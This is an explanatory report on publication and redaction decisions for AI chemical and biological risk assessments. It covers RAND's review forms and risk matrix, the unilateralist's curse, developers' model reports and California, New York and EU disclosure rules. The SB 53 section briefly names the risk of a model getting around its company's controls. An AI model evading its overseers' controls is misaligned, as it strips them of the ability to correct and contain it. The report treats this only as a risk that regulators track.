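Lewis and colleagues think uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating one is worse than overestimating it. They add that information that clarifies the size of a hazard is very valuable, and sometimes the only way to get it is to show the finding to more people, as with the 2013 toxin.

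Secrecy also makes it harder for people to start working on a problem. In *Anonymous answers*, a collection of interviews with biosecurity experts by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, one expert recalls that, as a newcomer, they found it surprisingly difficult even to define the problem. Delay is especially harmful in AI because results go out of date so quickly. If Larch waits a year to publish its assessment of Larch 4, most of its customers may be using Larch 5.

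### The Meselson Center's procedure

An organisation has more options if it thinks about publication before it starts a project, such as choosing a safer stand-in task or not recording certain details. *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity and Biosafety Risks* (2026), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), gives research funders a quick way to screen proposals. Its first question is whether the work will take place entirely on computers, as many AI assessments do. NTI was still developing its guidance for such work and told funders to use other guidelines in the meantime.

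RAND's Meselson Center, which works on biological threats, has a more detailed procedure that does cover research on AI. Atanda and colleagues published it in October 2025. It consists of two forms, and researchers complete both twice.

While writing the proposal, the lead researcher fills in Part I, which usually takes less than 30 minutes. The first question is whether the project is likely to discover a new type of information hazard, create a new example of a known type, or make an existing one worse. A researcher who answers "yes" or "maybe" describes the information, the possible harm and its severity, who might cause it, how to reduce the risk, and how the team plans to share its results. Part I also covers the project's benefits, including any unrelated to security that would be lost if the team dropped the project or restricted its results. The organisation's leadership then approves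 the project, rejects it, or stops work until precautions are in place.

Part II has 16 questions and takes about an hour. The deadline is eight weeks after the project starts or the project's midpoint, whichever comes first, so the team on a ten-week project has to finish the form by week five. By then the team should know more about what it is likely to find, but it can still change its plans. The questions cover how likely misuse is, and how well anyone could prevent, detect, trace or limit it. Atanda and colleagues accept "I don't know" as an answer to some of these questions, because a biologist may know nothing about tracing an attack.

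At the end of the project, before publication, the team goes through both forms again. Leadership compares the new answers with the old ones and looks for unexpected hazards.

The paper is inconsistent about projects that seem harmless at the start. One passage requires Part II for every approved project, but another ends the process early if the researcher sees no risk in Part I. The stricter version makes more sense for an AI assessment, because Larch can't know beforehand what its six specialists will get out of the chatbot, and a second look takes only an extra hour.

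### Who makes the decision

The lead researcher supplies the answers and the ratings, and leadership makes the decision. For hazards that are new, severe or hard to judge, leadership can bring in a group of internal and external experts, which the framework calls an independent review entity. The group can recommend full publication, publication with parts removed, restricted sharing or, rarely, not going ahead.

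This group has less independence than its name suggests, because leadership decides whether to convene it and can overrule it. That may be acceptable at a research institute, which has little to gain from hiding a result, but Larch's leadership sells the product being assessed. Atanda and colleagues acknowledge that their approach relies heavily on self-regulation, which can fall short. They suggest that organisations keep an internal log of decisions and consider publishing anonymised cases or statistics.

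They tried out their questions in a tabletop exercise and in dry runs on RAND projects. These trials can show that the forms are usable, but not that they lead to good decisions.

### From ratings to an action

The team rates likelihood from 1 ("almost no chance") to 5 ("almost certainly") and consequences from 1 ("negligible impact") to 5 ("catastrophic impact"). Atanda and colleagues adapted the likelihood scale from a seven-level scale in a US intelligence directive by merging the lowest two levels and the highest two.

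Each of the two scores is based on four questions. The team averages the four ratings for each score, converts each average into an "anchored" score, and looks up the pair in a five-by-five matrix, which gives a risk group with a recommended action.

| Risk group | Label for the outcome | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|
| Low | No disclosure risks | Proceed, with no restrictions |
| Intermediate | Some disclosure risks | Proceed, and publish the results without hazardous parts such as methods or sensitive data |
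| High | Major disclosure risks | Proceed, but share the results only with selected people who need to know |
| Critical | Major disclosure risks | Do not conduct the research |

An earlier chapter of the paper mentions only three categories, apparently because the high and critical groups have the same label. The actions for these two groups are very different, so an organisation that adopts the framework should use all four groups.

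The action for the critical group doesn't suit AI assessments well. If Larch cancels an assessment because the results might be too dangerous to share, it may release the chatbot without knowing what it can do. It would be safer to run the assessment with a very small team, or not to release the chatbot. The action also comes too late if the critical rating first appears in the final review, when the research is done.

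The action for the high group has a practical weakness. One expert RAND consulted warned that it is very difficult to control information after giving it to a government, even on a need-to-know basis.

### A worked example

In an example from Atanda and colleagues, a likelihood score of 3 and a consequence score of 2 put a study in the matrix's intermediate group. They note that a very unlikely but severe event can also end up there. Larch's own matrix is invented, but it matches RAND's on both points.

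| Likelihood | Consequence 1 | Consequence 2 | Consequence 3 | Consequence 4 | Consequence 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Low | Low | Intermediate | Intermediate |
| 2 | Low | Low | Intermediate | Intermediate | High |
| 3 | Low | Intermediate | Intermediate | High | High |
| 4 | Low | Intermediate | High | High | Critical |
| 5 | Intermediate | Intermediate | High | Critical | Critical |

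To practise, Larch tests whether its chatbot can help people cheat in a pumpkin-growing contest, and then must decide whether to publish the method. Its staff answer the four likelihood questions with 3, 3, 2 and 2, which average 2.5. They answer the four consequence questions with 2, 2, 2 and 3, which average 2.25. Larch rounds each average to the nearest whole number, rounding halves up, and gets 3 and 2. These scores put the study in the intermediate group, so Larch publishes the results but not the method.

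Suppose one person lowers one of the likelihood ratings from 3 to 2. The average drops to 2.25, which rounds to 2. The study moves to the low group, and Larch publishes everything, including the method.

Larch could have raised or lowered any of the eight ratings by a point, which makes 16 possible changes. Four of these would make the outcome less strict, and the other 12 would leave it the same. Larch can run this check in a minute on every real case. If a single point changes the action, leadership should discuss the case properly instead of relying on the matrix.

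### What the scores can't show

The numbers on these scales are ordinal, so a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. Many organisations nevertheless multiply likelihood by consequence to get a single risk score, and the result can depend on arbitrary choices such as where the numbering starts.

Suppose one danger scores 1 for likelihood and 5 for consequence, and another scores 2 for both. The products are 5 and 4, so the first danger looks worse. If Larch numbers the same five levels from 0 to 4, the products become 0 and 1, and the second danger looks worse, even though neither danger has changed.

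RAND's framework avoids this problem by looking up the pair of scores instead of multiplying them. But it averages ratings, which treats the gaps between levels as equal. Larch should also look at the highest rating, since an average can hide one alarming answer, as it can on an expert panel.

The matrix is least reliable for very unlikely events. Atanda and colleagues point out that a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance can fall into the same box. If an attack would harm a million people, the expected number of victims is 100 in the first case and 10,000 in the second. They recommend careful judgement for unlikely but severe events, possibly with a direct calculation of the expected harm. These events include mass-casualty chemical and biological attacks, for which Larch most needs the matrix. However, a direct calculation is only as good as the probability used, which nobody knows well.

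Other researchers avoid scoring formulas. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* gives reviewers of biological AI models a list of general criteria, such as how many worrying capabilities a model has, how severe each one is, and how widely it applies. This avoids false precision, but two reviewers can easily weigh the same criteria differently. Where they disagree is also harder to see than with a formula.

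The matrix also leaves out benefits. Atanda and colleagues call the risk group the primary consideration but not the only one, and expect leadership to weigh it against the benefits described in the forms. A busy leadership team could easily decide by the colour of the box alone. Larch can reduce this danger by applying the marginal test first and scoring each detail separately, so that one sensitive annex doesn't determine what happens to the whole document.

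### A committee that has to justify secrecy

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a stricter process, in which a committee approves each restriction, because researchers could otherwise use information hazards as an excuse to hide whatever they like. The committee would include at least the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert in the subject. A company could sometimes use its own safety team in place of the outside expert, but not for important safety claims. If a claim helps to justify releasing a model, as Larch's assessment does, the company would need a standing body that keeps minutes, similar to the boards that approve medical research on people.

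To restrict something, the committee has to put five things in writing:

- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
- how plausible this is and how much harm to expect
- whether redaction or controlled access would reduce the risk
- which of four levels of disclosure applies, from fully public to delayed release
- when, or under what condition, the committee will reconsider.

If any of these is missing, the committee has a reason to refuse the restriction. The burden of proof is therefore on whoever wants to withhold something. The Frontier Model Forum by default puts it on whoever wants to publish. For Larch's annex the two approaches would give the same answer, because the case for secrecy is easy to make. They would differ on something like the techniques testers used to improve the model's performance, where neither side can prove much.

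The five points omit what is already public and what readers would lose. Larch could add both, since it needs them for the marginal test and RAND's Part I already covers benefits.

Navaie would also require the organisation to disclose publicly that it has restricted something. Larch's entry in a public log might read: "Larch 4 risk assessment. Withheld: 300 test questions and one annex. Available to vetted outside experts. Next review: 1 June." The entry should name the type of material but not its subject, so that the log doesn't become an attention hazard. Under the Meselson Center's procedure, the public might never learn that the annex existed.

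Outsiders could use the log to appeal, arguing that a restriction is too broad, that the committee wasn't independent enough, or that the review date has passed. A new committee, with at least half of its members new to the case, would then review it. The new committee could see the disputed material, though the appellants would not have seen it.

Committee members would sign the log entry by name, which is the hardest part to accept for chemical and biological work. Navaie wants individuals to feel responsible for the decision, and this would probably make them more careful. But Larch has good reason to keep private the names of people who have read the annex. It could publish only the members' roles, though this would reduce their personal accountability.

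Nobody seems to have tested this committee in practice. Navaie had raters score eight alignment papers against a wider code of research standards, and they agreed well, but that doesn't show how a committee would handle a hazard. The closest track record is in scientific publishing. After the bird flu controversy, the American Society for Microbiology set up a committee to review worrying papers. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan said that the society had asked some authors for changes but had never rejected a paper over biosafety or biosecurity. This suggests that review doesn't have to lead to suppression, but it could also mean that the committee is lenient or that authors send their most worrying papers elsewhere.

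### When several organisations hold the same finding

So far Larch has been deciding alone. But suppose it and four other organisations independently discover a weakness that affects many chatbots. Publication would be harmful, but each organisation, though well-intentioned, has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five stay silent is 0.9^5, or about 59%. That leaves a 41% chance that at least one publishes, which is enough to cause the harm. With ten organisations, the chance would be 65%.

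Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse. The most optimistic person ends up making the decision, and the most optimistic member of a large group is probably too optimistic, even if nobody is selfish, reckless or biased towards publishing. As an example of a clear mistake, they describe how Thomas Austin, a landowner, released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so earlier and hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

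The 41% figure holds only if the organisations' errors are independent. If all five rely on the same expert, they will tend to be right or wrong together. If their errors always coincide, the chance falls to 10%. Real organisations are probably somewhere in between, since they read the same literature but employ different people.

Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013, working-paper version) discuss what a careful organisation should do if it can't consult others that hold the same information. It should ask what it would think if it were the only one in favour of publishing, because its decision only matters if nobody else publishes. This calls for a higher bar. In their model, a sole holder should publish if the estimated value is above zero, while one of four holders should publish only if the estimate is at least as large as a typical error.

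*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people often overlook this point and treat the curse as inevitable. The post considers 15 people who each judge correctly 75% of the time, where publishing is as likely to be good as bad. If everyone simply acts on their own judgement, a harmful paper has a 99% chance of being published. If they all reason carefully about the others, each person who favours publishing should do so only about 15% of the time. By the post's formulas, a harmful paper then has about a 43% chance of being published, and a useful paper has about an 18% chance of never appearing. If they confer and follow a majority vote, the chance of a mistake is below 2%.

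Before publishing, Larch should therefore try to find out who else has the finding and what they think of it. Describing the finding may itself spread the hazard, so Larch could start by telling a government institute or the Forum's information-sharing network only that it has found a weakness in a certain kind of safeguard. If others have reported something similar, Larch and the others can exchange their reasons for or against publishing over a secure channel and settle on a rule for deciding. They can also defer to an institution. For example, after two controversial studies in the early 2000s, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for dangerous content and take outside advice, which made it harder for an author to find the one editor who saw no problem.

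### The danger of a single veto

Publishing only if everyone agrees guards against one person wrongly releasing a dangerous finding, but, as Bostrom and colleagues point out, it also lets one person wrongly block a safe and useful one. If each of the five has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking such a finding dangerous, there is a 41% chance that at least one will block it.

| Rule for five holders | Chance that a dangerous finding comes out | Chance that a safe finding stays secret |
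|---|---|---|
| Any one can publish | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Four must agree | 0.05% | 8% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

A simple majority makes both mistakes rare. For a finding that could contribute to mass casualties, Larch might reasonably require four out of five to agree to publish, because publishing it wrongly would be much worse than withholding it wrongly. Requiring all five would add very little protection in absolute terms and would suppress many more harmless findings. These figures assume that errors are independent, so real groups would make more mistakes than the majority rows show.

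Reviewers can gain a veto that nobody formally gave them. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a company that makes DNA to order, told the National Academies workshop about the review of a report on weaknesses in the software that such companies use to screen orders. The reviewers' opinions varied widely, seemingly with their tolerance for risk. The most cautious reviewers had the most influence, because the text was cut until everyone was satisfied. Diggans wanted clearer norms for what counts as a significant information hazard.

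Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale, which develops AI models of proteins, had an easier time. The company had asked its reviewers to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks instead of hypothetical ones, and they reached agreement fairly quickly. The instruction may have helped, although the reviewers were also judging a different kind of product. Such an instruction could also make reviewers overlook a risk that has not yet appeared, which is a serious drawback when models improve so quickly. Larch could adopt a weaker version and require anyone who objects to publishing a detail to explain who could use that detail and for what.

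*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act without general consent, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their advice to conform. The model behind that advice also assumes that everyone is acting for the common good, so an employee who believes that Larch is hiding an embarrassing result behind a safety claim has little reason to defer to its leadership. Navaie's proposed appeal to a fresh committee would give that employee an alternative to publishing the material alone.

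## What do AI developers publish and withhold in practice?

Developers usually publish their verdict on a model, the kinds of tests they ran and most of the scores. They are much less likely to publish a test question, describe fully how they got the best performance out of the model, or say what result would have changed their verdict. Some of these omissions might protect the public, but others could not, because an attacker would have no use for the missing detail or could already find it in a published paper.

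### Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's September 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5.1 has about 16 pages on chemical and biological risks. It outlines two threat models, one for known weapons and one for novel ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, defines the novel-weapons model more precisely. The attackers would be a team with, for example, millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs. The AI model would have to replace specialists who number perhaps in the hundreds, and the weapon could do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

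The policy also suggests comparing this team with one that has only the best AI models of 2023. If Anthropic instead compared each model with the one before, it might find only a small increase each time and never conclude that a model had reached the threshold. These definitions let readers understand what the verdict means without describing a weapon.

The report gives results for five kinds of automated test.

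| Test | Result Anthropic would consider notable | Mythos 5.1's result | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 | None given |
| SecureBio's questions about laboratory problems | At least 0.221 | 0.58 | Experts averaged 0.221 |
| DNA design | Success on all 10 targets | 1 of 10 | None given |
| RNA sequence design | Above the 75th percentile of human participants | Reached | 57 skilled participants |
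| Predicting whether a harmless virus's shell will assemble | Better than a specialised AI model | Reached | None available |

The first three tests cover known weapons, and the last two cover novel ones. Mythos 5.1 reached the notable level on every test except DNA design, which Anthropic intends to drop. The company warns that its grading can reject designs that might work and accept some that wouldn't.

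Anthropic nevertheless concluded that the model could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel weapon. It treats the last two tests as early indicators, which a dangerous model would pass but a safe one might also pass. MCNAIR knows of no automated test for novel weapons that Anthropic has introduced since May 2026. The model now does well on both existing tests, so they offer little reassurance, and Anthropic's conclusion depends mostly on what human testers found.

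Much of that human evidence is public as well. Anthropic published the scale on which experts rated the model's help, from 0 (nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights like those of a world-leading expert), and plotted the individual ratings without names. The biologists' median was 2 (the model saved an expert meaningful time). Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert (a 3), and a third gave it a 0. Those three ratings also average 2, so publishing only averages would have made the chemists seem to agree with the biologists.

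The report even includes a result that fits poorly with the verdict. Five teams used the model to plan how to protect a crop from an invented disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and the other three had only general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart, and the best general team beat one specialist team on every measure. On this task, the model seems to have made up for most of the missing expertise, though five teams are too few for a firm conclusion. Anthropic could describe the exercise openly because it was about defence.

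The chemical and biological section contains no example question and marks no redactions. It doesn't give the number of questions in SecureBio's test, and for the three older tests it refers readers to earlier reports. Some test material is unpublished, including the 1,000 sequences for the last test in the table. The advantage Anthropic mentions is for measurement, not safety, because models can't have seen the material in training. When the report omits a detail without comment, the team may have thought it unimportant or never recorded it, so the omission doesn't show that Anthropic is hiding something.

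OpenAI was more explicit in its November 2026 report on GPT-6.2 Astra. It said it was withholding its two pandemic experts' specific findings and explained why.

### How three reports from 2025 compared with STREAM

In October 2025 Reed and colleagues scored three of the most detailed model reports of spring 2025 against STREAM: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some other developers had published no report on their flagship model, or too little to be worth scoring. All three reports came out before STREAM, so a low score does not mean that a company broke a rule it had accepted.

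For most tests, two of the three researchers separately judged whether the report satisfied each criterion fully, partially or not at all, and wrote down their reasons. Only one researcher made the first assessment of the Gemini report. The three then met to settle disagreements, by majority vote if necessary, and invited the companies to object. All three had helped to write STREAM, the standard they were applying. They assessed only benchmarks, so a developer got no credit for describing its red-teaming or uplift studies well.

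At most 23 of STREAM's 28 criteria apply to any one test, because some are alternatives. For example, the details to report for a test marked by people differ from those for a test marked by a model.

The o3 report at least partially met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test about laboratory procedures, but only 8 of 22 for a set of written questions about biological risk. The best results for any test were 11 of 23 in the Opus 4 report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report. A report that matched the best of the three on every criterion would have met 16 of the 23 at least partially, including 8 fully.

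OpenAI may have reported less about the biological risk questions than about the laboratory procedures test because the questions were more sensitive, or because the test was adapted from a public benchmark and OpenAI could take many of its details from an existing paper. The scores are consistent with either explanation.

None of the reports met the other seven criteria. Reed and colleagues highlight three of these criteria: an example question, a full account of elicitation (how the testers drew out the model's abilities), and the evidence that would have led to a different conclusion.

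### Have reports improved since?

Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, but they examined only a few months' worth. The table compares their findings with Anthropic's later report on Mythos 5.1, which they did not score.

| Detail | o3 (April 2025) | Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
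| Human score on SecureBio's test | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Statistical uncertainty on the same test | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Example question from any benchmark | No | No | No | No |
| Full account of elicitation | No | No | No | Partly |
| What evidence would have changed the verdict | No | Only test by test | No | Only test by test |

Anthropic's reporting improved on two of the five points. One is statistical uncertainty, which Google DeepMind had already reported in 2025. The other is elicitation, at least for the two tests on novel weapons. For RNA design, Anthropic says the model had eight attempts, each with a specialised processor, up to two hours of tool use and up to a million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes). The human participants had two to three hours. Readers can judge from this whether the comparison was fair, although they don't see the wording of the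 prompts.

Anthropic still only partly explains what would change its verdict. It gives the score it would consider notable on each automated test, and lists the weaknesses it considers disqualifying, such as poor strategic judgement and a lack of new ideas. It also says that no expert has yet rated a model as equal to a world-leading expert. But it doesn't say how many such ratings would change the verdict, or how it would measure whether a weakness had gone.

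The same problem came up with the next model. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are two names for one underlying model (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biological safeguards, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes some results from the model's report. In one exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' plans without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. No plan so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

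Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel weapons. Mowshowitz agrees, but asks what higher number would have crossed it, and whether 30 days or a feasibility score of 6 would have been enough. Without an answer, readers can't tell how close the model came to the threshold.

### Which omissions could safety justify?

Safety doesn't justify leaving out the number of questions in a test, the statistical uncertainty of a score, or human scores that the benchmark's creators have already published. Knowing that a test has 33 questions, for example, doesn't help anyone answer them. Reed and colleagues point out that developers could fix many of these gaps by summarising a few details from the benchmark's paper.

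A developer has a better case for withholding an example question, since some questions are dangerous to publish. But it can usually black out the sensitive words, as OpenAI did in a 2024 study of whether language models help people create biological threats. Publishing one question would also do little to spoil a private test for future models.

The case for withholding elicitation details is stronger, but it doesn't apply to all of them, since Anthropic has published time limits and numbers of attempts without obvious harm.

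Safety is a poor reason for developers to withhold what evidence would have changed their verdict, unless disclosing it would identify a dangerous topic. A better reason is that they weigh many kinds of evidence together and don't yet know how much each should count. Reed and colleagues accept this and ask only for an indicative set of results that would suggest a substantially higher risk. The developer could revise the set later. OpenAI already sets "indicative thresholds" for internal use, so publishing them would take little extra work.

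### What developers have promised to publish

A developer's past publications are only a rough guide to what it will publish next. Many developers also have safety frameworks, which set out how they intend to manage catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall (34%) and Cohere lowest (8%), with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

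Transparency is part of the governance category, where the median score was 20% and the best practices combined would have scored 75%. This gap was the widest of the four categories, so many companies could promise much more on governance by copying their peers. The category also covers matters such as audits and board oversight, so these figures don't measure transparency alone.

Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written commitments, and a company may publish more or less than it promised. They found a lot of discretionary wording, such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", and some commitments that had weakened over time without a clear explanation. They conclude that the frameworks are better at helping companies improve their own risk management than at helping outsiders hold those companies to account.

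Anthropic has since rewritten its framework, and in February 2026 it added a commitment to publish risk reports that cover all of its released models together. Under the current version, it publishes one every three to six months, in addition to the system card for each new model. The wording on redactions is still loose. The company "will aim to minimize redactions" and will "aim to give a brief justification" for each, but warns that many of these justifications will be very general.

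In the policy, Anthropic also commits to sharing information with governments about models that could help a well-resourced team make a novel weapon. It plans to identify the most worrying routes, work out how governments could detect and respond to them early, and share this with policymakers. Anthropic has concluded that neither Mythos 5.1 nor Mythos 5.2 crosses this threshold. The commitment apparently doesn't apply yet, though policymakers might prefer to hear about the routes before a model makes them easier.

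### The reasons developers give

Anthropic's policy gives a non-exhaustive list of four reasons for redacting a risk report: public safety ("not disclosing information that could be exploited to cause harm"), legal obligations (such as export controls and contracts), intellectual property and personal privacy. The introduction's examples of what redactions protect include "our training methods and organizations with whom we work", which sound more like commercial matters than public safety.

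Some reports are also brief for reasons that have little to do with secrecy. In the report on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says that once it has safeguards in place for a dangerous ability, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has that ability. This saves effort, but readers may learn less about more capable models.

Outsiders often can't tell why a developer left out a particular detail, as with the black bar in Larch's document. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may omit details of elicitation because these could help attackers or because they are commercially valuable, but don't try to say which reason applies.

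Outsiders can still narrow down the possible reasons by comparing reports. Google DeepMind left out the human scores on SecureBio's test, although OpenAI and Anthropic had both included them in their reports. Since the scores were already public, neither safety nor trade secrecy is a plausible reason. The team may have been in a hurry, not thought to include them, or preferred not to point out that the model did better than experts.

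Comparison works less well for private tests and redacted passages, because readers have nothing to compare. Anthropic's promise to disclose every redaction should help a little, since readers would know how much was missing. They would also learn something about the company's priorities if, for example, most of the redactions in a chapter on biological weapons cited intellectual property. In the February 2026 risk report, the public version of a section on a different danger lacked five passages that the evaluator METR could read, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

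A company that gives a false reason for a redaction could be caught by its own employees. Anthropic says at least 200 employees will see each final risk report without redactions. Any of them could notice that a cut attributed to public safety only hid something embarrassing, and they can complain anonymously inside the company. Anthropic's promise to disclose redactions covers its risk reports but not its system cards, which contain most of the test results for each new model. The rules are still changing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists "redaction scope and transparency" among the policy changes since the previous report.

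Even when a company discloses something embarrassing, readers may overlook it. Constantin considers the gap in Anthropic's contractor filters the most serious disclosure in the August report, but it appeared in the fourth section, and most press coverage led with the company's higher estimate of the risk from misaligned AI.

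## What does the law require, and what do governments publish of their own assessments?

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI all call for a public summary of a developer's risk assessment, and let the developer leave out sensitive details. The main difference is that the EU's AI Office receives those details by default, while the two American states mostly don't. Governments also run their own chemical and biological tests, and what they publish ranges from detailed scores for named models to nothing.

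### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heavier duties and the fines apply only to "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million. The full text is in AGORA's database of AI laws, under *California Senate Bill 53* (2025).

The law concerns catastrophic risks, which it defines as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. One listed cause is expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon. The definition excludes information that people can get in "a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion resembles the marginal test, but it is unclear how it applies to a chatbot that combines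 many scattered facts into one useful answer.

A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it sets danger thresholds, chooses safeguards and uses outside assessors. By the time it releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside involvement. A system card can serve as the transparency report.

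The developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law, but not to protect its reputation. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", and must keep the unredacted text for five years.

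For example, Larch might write: "Two paragraphs removed. They describe a weakness in our safeguards. Reason: public safety." If even that note would point attackers towards the weakness, Larch could write less. This exception is sensible for attention hazards, but it also helps a company that prefers to be vague.

The word "summaries" probably matters more than the redaction rules. If Larch writes a summary that never mentions the annex, then on a plain reading it has no redactions to explain. However, SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. Larch might break this rule if its summary described the risk as moderate and omitted a test showing otherwise, but probably wouldn't if the summary merely lacked detail.

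SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and vulnerabilities from their transparency reports. The R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warns that detailed reports could expose both. A developer could still misjudge what is dangerous to publish, since the law doesn't require anyone to review a report before it comes out.

### What California's authorities receive

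Large developers also send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the public can't obtain the summaries through a records request.

These summaries cover only risks from the developer's internal use of its models, such as a model getting around the company's controls. Larch therefore doesn't have to send its assessment of what an outsider could do with Larch 4.

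Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. A gap that testers find in a filter doesn't qualify, because an incident involving weapons meets the definition only if it causes actual harm.

SB 53 does not give any agency a routine right to read the unredacted text that developers have to keep. The attorney general, the only official who can sue for penalties (up to $1 million per violation), could presumably demand the text during an investigation.

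### New York's RAISE Act

New York's redaction rules are almost word for word the same as California's. They permit redactions on the same grounds, and developers must likewise describe and justify their redactions and keep the unredacted information for five years. The rules appear in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the text of the amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

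Under an earlier version, which Hochul signed in December 2025, developers would have had to give the state's homeland security division and attorney general access to their unredacted safety protocols, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. They would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted report of the audit. The amendments removed New York's main check on redactions before anyone had used it. They replaced the protocols with California-style frameworks and dropped the audit, as the law firm Cooley explains in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

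The amended law is still stricter than California's in a few ways. Repeat violations can cost up to $3 million. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the confidential summaries about internal use and can pass them to other agencies. Cooley notes that the office can also consider additional reporting or publication requirements, so New York might be able to add them without passing another law.

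### The EU Code of Practice

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. The chapter applies to the most capable models. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse is one of four risks that every signatory must assess.

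A signatory gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission, a full Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. The signatory may redact the report only if national security laws require it. In the report, the signatory explains why it considers the risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. It also describes the test results, the safeguards and their limitations. For each relevant test, it includes at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs.

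The AI Office therefore gets real test items and something close to a statement of what would change the assessment's conclusion, both of which developers seldom publish. Because the samples are chosen at random, a developer can't pick five flattering ones. Random selection also means that some samples could be dangerous, and the AI Office will hold such material from every major developer that signs. The Act obliges officials to keep it confidential, but a single store of it would be a tempting target for state hackers.

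Measure 10.2 calls for the developer to publish only a summarised version of the report, with high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, and only so far as publication is necessary to assess or mitigate the risks. The developer can remove material that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. It needn't publish a summary for a model that qualifies under the Code as similarly safe as, or safer than, one already assessed.

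Measure 10.2 doesn't require the developer to mark or explain what it removed, so the European public may know less than the Californian public about where material was removed, even though a European regulator may know much more than a Californian one.

Under the Act's timetable, the duties apply from August 2025 and the Commission can enforce them from August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, but Meta declined.

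### One finding under three sets of rules

Suppose Larch is large enough for all these rules to apply, has signed the Code, and releases Larch 4 in February 2027. In Larch's tests, the chatbot raises the success rate of small trained groups at one stage of a stand-in task from 20% to 50%, and the filter fails to block this help for one kind of request.

| Part of the finding | California and New York | EU |
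|---|---|---|
| The chatbot raises the risk moderately | Public | Public, in outline |
| The rise from 20% to 50% | Public if Larch includes it in the summary | AI Office; public if Larch chooses |
| Which stage it was | Larch can keep it private | AI Office |
| Test questions and answers | Larch can keep them private | AI Office, as random samples |
| The kind of request the filter misses | Larch can keep it private | AI Office, as a limitation of the safeguards |
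| A notice that something is missing | Required for a redaction, but apparently not for an omission from a summary | Not required |

Under the two American state laws, Larch may be the only organisation that knows about the weak filter. Neither law requires it to tell a government institute or other developers, though it could do so voluntarily, and the Frontier Model Forum's tiers would support that.

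None of these laws prevents Larch from publishing too much. They set a minimum for disclosure and permit redactions but don't require them, so a reckless developer could publish the whole annex online without breaking the transparency rules, though it might break other laws.

### Federal override and enforcement

SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Congress hadn't passed such a law by early December 2026, although members had drafted some. A House proposal from June would require large developers to disclose catastrophic risks and would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws.

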